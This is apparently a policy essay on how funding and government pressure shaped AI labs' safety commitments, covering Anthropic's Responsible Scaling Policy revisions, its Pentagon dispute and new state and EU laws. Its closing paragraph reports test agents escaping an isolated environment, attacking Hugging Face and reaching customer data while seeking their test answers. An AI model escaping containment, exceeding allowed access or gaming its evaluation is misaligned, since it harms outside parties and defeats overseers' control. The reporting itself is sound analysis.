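The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA, 2026) said in February 2026 that it had increased its stake in Anthropic as part of the company's $30 billion round. MGX co-led that round, according to Anthropic. Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reports that QIA invested again in a later $65 billion round. *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that MGX did well from Anthropic's stock market listing in November. Neither fund is known to have received a board seat or a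 veto, which is consistent with Amodei's limit but does not rule out soft power.

### What the labs asked of Washington

The labs needed some things that only governments could provide, especially faster permits and new transmission lines. In March 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each sent the White House proposals for its planned AI strategy. OpenAI asked for special zones where data centres and power plants could get permits quickly, and for a national effort to build transmission lines. It also proposed that labs work voluntarily with the federal government in return for relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures. Anthropic asked for faster permits too, along with 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. It also wanted the government to get better at testing models for national security risks, and unlike OpenAI it did not ask for fewer rules.

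OpenAI had once asked for more regulation. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead. OpenAI's need for energy probably did not start this change, but may have reinforced it, since by then the company had reasons to please the Trump administration, including its plans for Stargate. OpenAI had already opposed a California safety bill in August 2024, five months before it announced Stargate, and its submission relied heavily on competition with China.

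### Promises to protect household electricity bills

Labs also made new commitments because of their demand for power. When a utility builds lines and plants for a data centre, it can spread the cost across all its customers, and people near proposed sites objected to paying. In January 2026 OpenAI promised to pay its own way on energy at its Stargate sites so that local prices would not rise. On 11 February, a day before it announced the $30 billion round, Anthropic promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres needed. It also promised to bring new power plants online or cover price increases caused by its demand. In March OpenAI, xAI and several larger technology companies signed a similar pledge at the White House.

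These promises could be expensive, and the labs made them while they were raising and spending record sums. A lab's need for resources can therefore lead it to make new commitments as well as weaken existing ones, depending on who controls the resources. Residents and state regulators can delay a data centre, so a lab has a reason to offer them something. People who might be harmed by a dangerous model have no comparable leverage over a lab that needs electricity.

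Anthropic's promise on electricity applied in full to data centres that partners develop for the company. For capacity leased in existing data centres, Anthropic said only that it was exploring ways to address the effect on prices. Three months later it rented Colossus 1, which was already running, so the full promise did not cover it.

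## February 2026, when Anthropic raised $30 billion and dropped its promise to pause

On 12 February 2026 Anthropic announced that it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, including the new money, so the investors bought just under 8% of the company. The Singaporean state investment fund GIC and the American firm Coatue led the round. Anthropic mentioned no board seats, vetoes or conditions in its announcement. It quoted a GIC executive who praised it for "setting a new standard for safety, performance, and scale", so at least one lead investor publicly counted safety among the company's attractions.

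On 24 February Anthropic published version 3.0 of its RSP, without the promise to pause. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, wrote that many staff could see early discussion of such a policy in January 2025, and drafts close to the final text for at least three months before publication. Mowshowitz quotes these remarks in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and adds that the board approved the changes only "very recently". The February investors therefore invested while a draft without the promise was circulating inside the company, and it is unclear whether Anthropic told them about it.

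### Two smaller revisions in 2025

Anthropic had already revised the policy twice in 2025. Version 2.1, dated 31 March, added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme and split the threshold for AI research into two. It also dropped Anthropic's promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built a model at the current one. Anthropic said that dangerous abilities do not come neatly grouped into levels, so it would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It still promised to specify the safeguards for each threshold before training a model that reached it. The old promise would soon have come due, because Anthropic first activated ASL-3 protections that May.

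Version 2.2 followed on 14 May and reduced the range of insiders whom ASL-3 security had to stop from stealing model weights. Until then, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. It now excluded every "sophisticated" insider, meaning anyone who had or could request access to the systems that process model weights, a group that included the employees best placed to steal them.

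Anthropic argued that the danger from biological misuse comes from large numbers of people using an unprotected model, and that this was more likely to result from a general method of defeating the model's refusals than from theft. It also thought that the few employees who could steal a model did not add much to the risk. But a single insider could give any number of people an unprotected model by publishing the weights.

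Anthropic narrowed the promise shortly before it would have had to keep it, when it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections, later that month. It may also have discovered while preparing for the release that the wider standard was unrealistic. According to GovAI, Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, later emphasised how much effort ASL-3 had taken.

### The old promise and its replacement

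In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic still publicly committed not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. If tests could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, Anthropic would treat the model as having crossed it. If the required safeguards were not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking certain answers or keeping the weights on an isolated network.

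If the interim measures failed, Anthropic would replace the model with a weaker one, or delete its weights if the problem was security. It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until its security was good enough. It expected to need these stronger restrictions only rarely.

| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause commitment | Anthropic withdraws, deletes or stops training models that it cannot protect to the required standard | Anthropic promises to delay only in two situations, which depend on its rivals | Made conditional |
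| Safety levels | Each threshold calls for a named standard, though ASL-4 is mostly unwritten | The levels describe existing protections; for future models, developers should make a "strong argument" that the risk is contained | Softer duty |
| Company plans and industry recommendations | Anthropic presents the safeguards as its own commitments, with an exception for reckless rivals | Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections whatever rivals do; it recommends stronger ones for the whole industry | Narrowed |
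| Frontier Safety Roadmap | None | Public goals for safety work, which are "not hard commitments" | New |
| Risk Reports | Summaries of tests and safeguards when Anthropic releases a model | A report every three to six months on all public models and the riskier internal ones, including whether the benefits justify the risks | Strengthened |
| External review | Advice from outside experts and a yearly check on procedure | The yearly check remains; Anthropic must also commission a full public review if a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits important information | Strengthened |

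Anthropic weakened its promises about future models but, as GovAI points out, did not lower any protection already in place. The old policy required strong safeguards by default, which Anthropic could lower if a rival was reckless. Anthropic now starts from its current safeguards and has to strengthen them only if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

The difference is clearest in security. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to protect any model that could dramatically speed up AI progress from theft by foreign states. Version 3.0 made this a recommendation to the industry, and Anthropic itself promised to complete ambitious research projects on security. Anthropic also removed a lower threshold: if a model could do all the work of a junior researcher, the company would have had to explain how it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. It dropped radiological and nuclear weapons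 from the policy, along with a promise to keep assessing cyberattacks. GovAI found no explanation for these removals and guessed that Anthropic now thought such risks unlikely to be catastrophic.

The additions strengthen the policy somewhat. Anthropic now reports on its internal models, which can be dangerous before release, and explains its reasons for proceeding. GovAI knew of no other leading developer that did this in such a structured way. The Long-Term Benefit Trust also gained a veto. If Anthropic decides to proceed largely because rivals' models already pose similar risks, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report. The old policy only required Anthropic to consult the trust before changing the rules.

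But Anthropic still writes the Risk Reports, sets its own goals and grades its own progress. Outside reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and they publish their findings, but Anthropic has to call them in only under narrow conditions. It defined a "highly capable" model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In February Anthropic said that none of its models required a review yet, though it was running trials. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that by October METR was questioning the methods behind the Risk Reports.

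### When Appendix A requires a delay

Anthropic put what remained of the pause commitment in an appendix on competitors. The appendix describes three scenarios, and in two of them Anthropic promises to delay development and release if necessary.

In one scenario, Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then hold back until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. In another, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. Anthropic must then match their overall level of safety before it proceeds. In the last, a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic must then make a significant effort to match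 it, but need not delay.

A hypothetical lab with the same policy has just trained a highly capable model and cannot yet make the strong argument. In this example, two months counts as "soon".

| What the lab knows about its rivals | Must it delay? |
|---|---|
| One rival is two months behind and has weak safeguards | No |
| One rival is two months behind, and the lab cannot tell how good its safeguards are | No |
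| Two rivals are two months behind, and only one has strong safeguards | No |
| Two rivals are two months behind, and both have strong safeguards | Yes, until it matches them |
| Every rival is eighteen months behind | Yes, until it can make the argument or its lead is no longer significant |

A lab that is slightly ahead will usually be free to continue. It has no long lead to give up, and a single careless or secretive rival releases it from the duty to match the others. Both duties also require clear or strong evidence before they apply, so uncertainty about rivals favours continuing. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a leader that knows a rival is close is most tempted to cut precautions, yet the appendix requires least of a lab in that position.

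Even a lab with a long lead would have to delay for only a limited time. Suppose it considers a lead significant only if it exceeds six months. If its rivals keep their pace, a lab with an eighteen-month lead would have to wait at most twelve months, after which it may proceed even if its safeguards are unfinished. With a two-month lead, it would not have to wait at all. Anthropic did not define "soon" or "significant", so the lab would have to choose the numbers itself, just when its choice would determine whether it could sell its product.

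The duty to match careful rivals could still help to preserve strong safeguards. If two leading labs both adopted it and both had strong safeguards, neither could weaken them without breaking its policy, though if both had weak safeguards, neither would have to improve. Both delay clauses apply only to highly capable models, so a model that could help to make a new biological weapon would not trigger them unless it could also speed up research dramatically.

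### Anthropic's reasons and the replies

Anthropic's main reason for dropping the promise was a collective action problem. If it paused while careless developers went ahead, they would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone", as quoted by Futurism. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that he saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". It also reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

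GovAI agreed that the collective action problem was real, but it already existed in 2023, when Anthropic stressed that it was making its promise unilaterally. Since 2024 the policy had also contained an exception in case rivals acted recklessly. In version 3.0 Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". The problem explains why a lab would want such an exception, but not why Anthropic needed to replace the one it had.

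Mowshowitz pointed out that the new policy lets Anthropic cross the line first, even if the added risk is large. The old exception applied after somebody else had crossed it, when Anthropic's own model would make little difference. Kaplan defended the change by describing a case in which Anthropic was not "contributing any additional risk to the ecosystem", but the new policy does not limit Anthropic to such cases. Kaplan also said that Anthropic was committed to doing as well as its competitors or better if all of them were "transparently doing the right thing". Mowshowitz answered that being only as responsible as the least responsible major rival was no comfort, though he expected Anthropic to do better than that in practice.

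GovAI gives a stronger argument for the change. The promise gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have forced it to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause. GovAI saw three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and then use the exception, or drop it openly. It preferred the last, partly because using the exception would tempt Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk. But Anthropic can still make that argument in a Risk Report. Requiring the trust's approval, as Anthropic now must, addresses this temptation better than removing the promise does.

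Anthropic has good evidence for its complaint that the thresholds are ambiguous, including the biology tests and the inconclusive laboratory trial. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, and unclear results are weak evidence for persuading them. The ambiguity did much less damage to the pause commitment itself, because version 2.2 had Anthropic treat an unclear result as if the threshold had been crossed. Anthropic did this for ASL-3 and reported that the safeguards came at a reasonable cost. Unclear results are a reason to drop the promise only when the safeguards they would trigger are too expensive or impossible.

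Chris Painter of METR told TIME that Anthropic was moving its safety plans into "triage mode" because methods of assessing risk were not keeping up with the models. He liked the new transparency but worried that without clear thresholds the danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

Anthropic also blamed the political climate, saying governments had come to care more about competitiveness and growth than about safety. It published the new policy the same week it faced a Pentagon deadline in a dispute over military uses of Claude. GovAI replied that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it. One commenter quoted by Mowshowitz accused the company of treating political will as beyond its influence, when its chief executive had helped to weaken that will by publicly dismissing a pause. Some governments had still acted, and Anthropic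 credited the RSP with helping to inspire laws in California, New York and the European Union, although those laws mainly require developers to publish and follow frameworks, not to meet a fixed safety standard.

The last reason was that no lab could build the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic's example was SL5, the research institute RAND's highest security level, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND called SL5 "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies. But the standard that Anthropic turned into a recommendation corresponds to SL4, one level lower. The example is still relevant because Anthropic warned in version 2.2 that a model able to speed up AI progress might need more than ASL-4 security, but the difficulty of reaching SL5 does not show that Anthropic could not have kept its promise on SL4.

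None of these reasons concerns fundraising, though they involve money indirectly. Anthropic warned that safeguards at higher levels might not be possible at a reasonable cost, and in version 3.0 it wrote that safety work can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". GovAI thought Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises, such as guaranteeing minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, or requiring the board's approval before releasing models above a certain level. A minimum investment would have restored something like the link between safety promises and company finances that Anthropic had deleted in 2024.

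### Whether Anthropic broke its promise

Anthropic had always been able to amend the RSP, and it did so openly. But it gave no advance notice, and version 3.0 took effect the day it was published. If Anthropic had followed the two-year delay that Kydland and Prescott proposed for new rules, the pause commitment would have stayed in force until 2028.

Anthropic had the power to amend its promise, but people may still have reasonably relied on it. In 2023 the company said that it expected to loosen the rules substantially only in an extreme emergency, and its staff defended them as firm. When a critic complained that year that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted its commitment to pause. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told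 him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Mowshowitz reports both accounts, along with Hubinger's later defence that he had claimed only that the policy stated clear lines, not that the lines would never move.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, argued that Anthropic had benefited from that impression. He said the company and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and promote voluntary promises when governments were more willing to adopt strict rules. He thought it plausible, but could not confirm, that Anthropic had also used them to win investment from people concerned about safety.

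Thomas, speaking for himself, replied that no version of the RSP had explained exactly what a "commitment" was. But he accepted that the 2023 text and many employees had presented a much more "ironclad" view than version 3.0 reflects, and he called this poor judgment that deserved criticism, including of himself. He agreed that the RSP had played some part in recruitment, disputed the claim about regulation, and declined to discuss fundraising. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about the investors, the promise helped Anthropic raise money, and Anthropic dropped it when keeping it threatened to become expensive. No investor has publicly confirmed this.

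GovAI was less troubled, because the exception had made the commitment conditional and GovAI had never thought a pause likely. But it also found that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was binding.

On this evidence, Anthropic broke a promise. It withdrew a commitment it had encouraged others to rely on, and by its own account the situation the exception was written for had not arisen. The breach would have been worse if Anthropic had kept the wording and quietly ignored it, or had changed it just before a release. Mowshowitz credited the company with announcing the change early, although he thought Anthropic had already been deciding mostly case by case. A promise can also be broken for good reasons. Habryka, one of the sharpest critics, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wanted the company held to account for having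 made it.

Anthropic gave up its pause commitment before reaching the levels at which keeping it would have been most burdensome. It said openly that it wanted to restructure the policy before then. Time inconsistency would explain this, but a lab that had honestly concluded that the promise was a mistake would have done the same.

### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the new policy four times between April and July 2026. In version 3.1, on 2 April, it answered one criticism by adding that it could still pause in situations that Appendix A does not cover, and that it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. This did not oblige Anthropic to pause, and the company described the changes in that version as mostly clarifications. It also slightly loosened its review commitment, promising to seek comprehensive internal feedback on each Risk Report rather than comments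 from separate internal reviewers.

Anthropic later used its option to pause. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company stopped the general release of new advanced models at the end of November so that safety and security could keep up. Mowshowitz had written in April that he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever made an important sacrifice by pausing for an extended period. It is debatable whether the six-week delay is long enough to count.

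Version 3.2, dated 29 April, was the clearest improvement. Besides approving the outside reviewers, the trust can now demand an external review of any Risk Report, public or private, even if the model is not highly capable. Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly on training, tests and safeguards. The power to demand reviews partly corrects version 3.0's narrow conditions for external review, but the trust has to choose to use it.

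In version 3.3, on 26 May, Anthropic made its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons stricter in one way and looser in another. The threshold had covered models that could significantly help a capable team cause damage "far beyond" that of Covid-19. It now also counts weapons whose effects would be only comparable to those of Covid-19, but instead of just providing significant help, the model must be able to replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

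The most important loosening came on 8 July, when version 3.4 changed the threshold for automated research. This threshold now defines a "highly capable" model and so determines when Appendix A can require a delay. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the competitive cost, or if the overall pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation.

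Doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one. If computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. At double the pace, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year, not 18-fold.

In July Anthropic settled how to measure this. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but AI researchers double it relative to what it would have been, so the observed pace is unchanged. Anthropic decided that this does not count as crossing the threshold, because the two effects might continue to cancel out and the threshold is meant to detect runaway self-improvement. But if the shortage ended, progress would speed up abruptly, and the lab might not have prepared the safeguards that an earlier crossing would have required.

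Version 3.4 also reduced the number of employees who can read the Risk Reports in full. Anthropic had promised the unredacted text to all staff with regular clearance, who could object if the public version hid something important. It now promises that text to at least 200 employees and gives the others a minimally redacted version. Its stated reasons, the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information, are sensible, but fewer people can now check what the public version leaves out. A report may also describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. However, Anthropic must now disclose the existence of each redaction in the public version, which it had already begun to do.

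Version 3.4 is the latest known version of the RSP. Since then Anthropic has changed the Roadmap, which is easier to revise. One of the original goals, set on 19 February, was to be at least as good at getting around its biological and chemical safeguards as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic built an automated system to do this and declared the goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). This is some evidence that a goal without a penalty can still produce safety work, although Anthropic judged its own result and did not have to delay a product to meet the goal. The Roadmap of 19 October also sets a goal closer to the old promise. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace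 Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### The review of major contracts

Under the RSP, the Responsible Scaling Officer must review major contracts for consistency with the policy. In version 2.2, Anthropic defined these as "i.e., deployment partnerships", meaning agreements with companies that offer Claude to their own customers. In version 3.0, Anthropic changed "i.e." to "e.g.", so the duty can now extend to compute contracts and investment agreements. The SpaceX contract of May 2026 is an obvious candidate for review because it puts Claude's weights on a rival's premises.

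The officer works for Anthropic, and the policy neither requires the company to publish the reviews nor explicitly empowers the officer to block a contract. The rewrite also left fewer commitments that a contract could conflict with. Under version 2.2, an agreement to deliver a new model by a fixed date could have conflicted with the duty to withhold any model that lacked adequate safeguards. Under version 3.0, the same agreement would be consistent with the policy as long as Anthropic kept its existing protections and neither of the delay clauses in Appendix A applied.

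## 2026: what governments demanded and what laws now require

On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic published version 3.0 of its RSP, its chief executive met the American defence secretary and received an ultimatum. The Pentagon, a customer, wanted Anthropic to remove its last limits on military use of Claude. By contrast, California and the European Union had started to require by law that labs follow the safety frameworks they publish, and New York was about to do the same.

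### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's usage policy for the military was already looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

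In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, and the Pentagon asked for a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law did not anticipate, so a lawful use could still be dangerous. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

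At the February meeting, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. If Anthropic did not accept the clause by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would label the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The threats were hard to reconcile because they implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

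Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the label and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military business. According to CGTN (2026), no American company had publicly received the label before.

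### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced that night that it would supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. It said it shared Anthropic's two concerns and had written them into the agreement, along with a ban on using its models for high-stakes automated decisions about people. The models would run only in the cloud, with OpenAI's safeguards in place and its security-cleared staff involved.

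The contract language OpenAI published let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. Anthropic had wanted a prohibition that covered even lawful uses, whereas OpenAI's limit depended on rules the government writes. OpenAI said later changes to those rules would not loosen the limit, because the contract referred to them as they stood at signing. A few days later, after criticism from its own staff and others, OpenAI added an explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and Altman admitted that the company had rushed the announcement.

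OpenAI may have obtained better practical protection than Anthropic had. A lab that runs its own safeguards can detect some forbidden uses, whereas Anthropic relied on the customer's assurances. But OpenAI accepted a narrower written limit on weapons, as well as the general clause that Anthropic had refused.

### The court rulings

The Pentagon based the label on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation on 26 March, and the government appealed. On 8 April, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other. The court weighed the needs of a military at war against "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company," as quoted by MeriTalk.

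Lin gave her full ruling on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, had given the company no chance to respond first, and had exceeded its powers under the statute. The government had claimed that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after installation, but later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model of its kind. Its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin found that hard to believe, because the Pentagon had kept negotiating after it announced the label and had told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close". She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

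On 25 September the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. That fear could apply to future versions of Claude even if Anthropic cannot access the version already installed. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work.

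Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October. It argued that the decision would expose American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

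### A limit on use compared with a duty to pause

The lost contract was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.7% of the $14 billion run-rate revenue that Anthropic reported that February. The ban on contractors was far more dangerous. Amazon and Google both sell to the Pentagon and supply Anthropic with computing, so a literal reading of the ban would have cut Anthropic off from the machines that run Claude.

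The Justice Department later retreated from that reading. It told Lin's court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*. By May, Anthropic's main commercial problem was too little compute for its customers. But Amodei could not have known in February that the damage would be so limited. He refused while facing a threat to the whole business, so the two prohibitions count as promises that survived.

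The other restrictions did not survive, because Anthropic had offered to give up most of them during the negotiations. In the same week, it dropped its promise to pause, arguing that stopping alone would not help. The same argument could apply to refusing the Pentagon contract, since OpenAI was ready to sign one within hours. The collective action problem therefore cannot fully explain why Anthropic abandoned one commitment and defended the other.

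Cost probably explains part of the difference. A lab that prohibits two uses risks losing some customers but can still sell its newest model to everyone else. A duty to pause can stop all sales of that model until the safeguards are ready, while the compute bills continue. The prohibitions were also easier to apply. Anthropic could tell from the proposed contract that signing it would break them, whereas a pause depends on tests for dangerous abilities, and those tests often give unclear results.

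The two commitments also have different purposes. A pause is meant to lower the risk to the world, which also depends on what rivals do. A company can refuse to take part in mass surveillance because it thinks doing so is wrong, even if other companies do it. Anthropic told the court that dropping the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". If its leaders believed that, they would have valued these limits highly whatever their competitors did.

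Money may have helped Anthropic hold out. It had announced a $30 billion funding round two weeks before the deadline, so it did not need the Pentagon's payments to cover its bills. This is one of the few cases in which outside capital plausibly protected a promise. It is also an easy case in one respect, because the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was about who would decide how Claude could be used, and nobody outside the Pentagon can check whether it observed the limits while they were in force.

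### The export-control order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. In an executive order in June, the government had asked labs to give it early access to their models voluntarily and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

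The order did what a pause commitment is supposed to do, but it didn't depend on Anthropic's willingness to bear the cost, including its compute bill. The company came through the interruption well enough to list its shares in November, which is some evidence that a lab of its size can afford a stop of a few weeks. A stop of several months could be much more harmful, because customers would have time to move to a competitor.

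An order like this is a poor substitute for a safety framework. Export controls exist to keep technology from foreign rivals and enemies, and a government can apply or lift them for reasons unrelated to whether a model's safeguards work. This order also applied to only one company while its competitors kept selling. In the race model, a rule that slows every team is more useful.

### What the laws require of a published framework

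California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. Before 2026, a lab that ignored its own framework risked little beyond public criticism, but California's attorney general can now seek a fine.

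New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. The version the state legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a lab to show it complies with the binding AI Act. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed. The code goes further than the American laws because signatories must decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, and must not go ahead if they are not. This is the closest thing in current law to a pause commitment, but each company writes its own criteria for what is acceptable.

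| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Must the lab follow its framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it has signed the code |
| If the lab changes the framework | It publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days of a material change | Much the same as in California | It records its reasons and sends the new text to the EU's AI Office within five working days |
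| Reporting serious incidents | Usually within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Between two and 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American fines are tiny beside the sums at stake. At its run rate in February 2026, Anthropic earned $1 million in less than 40 minutes. Such a fine would barely matter to the hypothetical lab from the theory section, which loses $9 billion by withdrawing its product and values its promise at $5 billion. The maximum European fine would be about $1.1 billion on that lab's yearly revenue of $36 billion, which still would not change its decision to keep selling. However, the European Commission can also have a model taken off the market.

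A lab can often avoid the fine by changing its framework first, and under SB 53 the change can take effect before outsiders have read it. But the law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. Quietly breaking a promise therefore now carries a legal risk that a lab can avoid by openly withdrawing the promise.

### Why the labs keep two documents

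Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 and kept the RSP as a voluntary policy. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also covers SB 53 and serves as the public summary of the framework OpenAI must have under the European code. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

There are sensible reasons for the split. Laws define catastrophic risk and the models they cover in their own terms, which may not match those a lab uses in its research. A lab might also promise less if every ambitious goal in its policy could lead to a fine. But the risk of fines also gives it a reason to put only the minimum into the document that a state can enforce. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says it is "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements" of the various laws.

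| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Persuasion | Removed in April 2025 | Covered as "harmful manipulation" |
| Models that OpenAI has not released | Critical models need safeguards during development | Covers some internal use, where a model might get around human oversight |
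| Reckless rivals | OpenAI may lower its safeguards on certain conditions | No such clause |
| Changes | The company's leadership decides | A committee of the nonprofit's board oversees material changes, and OpenAI publishes them with reasons within 30 days |

The legal document is stricter than the voluntary one in some respects. The European code partially restored persuasion as a covered risk, but OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory", sets no measurable tiers for it, and still prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand. In the legal document, OpenAI commits not to release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, whatever its rivals do. But it decides what is acceptable through a "holistic judgment" of the evidence, which would make a breach hard to prove.

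Labs can therefore still loosen their voluntary policies with few legal obstacles. SB 53 requires a lab to justify changes to the framework it publishes under that law, but not changes to its voluntary policies. Anthropic gave reasons for dropping its pause commitment from the RSP, though SB 53 did not require it to. Both Anthropic and OpenAI still face some legal limits, because a voluntary policy that misdescribes what the company does could count as a misleading statement. OpenAI must also respect the conditions that two attorneys general attached to its restructuring.

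### Alleged breaches

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent accusation under SB 53 in February 2026. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The group said OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards against misalignment that its Preparedness Framework required for models at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. No penalty is known to have followed. A legal duty to follow a safety rule is weaker when the lab that wrote the rule can also explain afterwards what it meant.

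A much more serious event in July exposed a gap in the law. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in what was supposed to be an isolated environment. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 AI agents running on those models escaped to the internet and spent two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The agents got into five customer datasets. Hugging Face concluded that the agents had been looking for the answers to their test.

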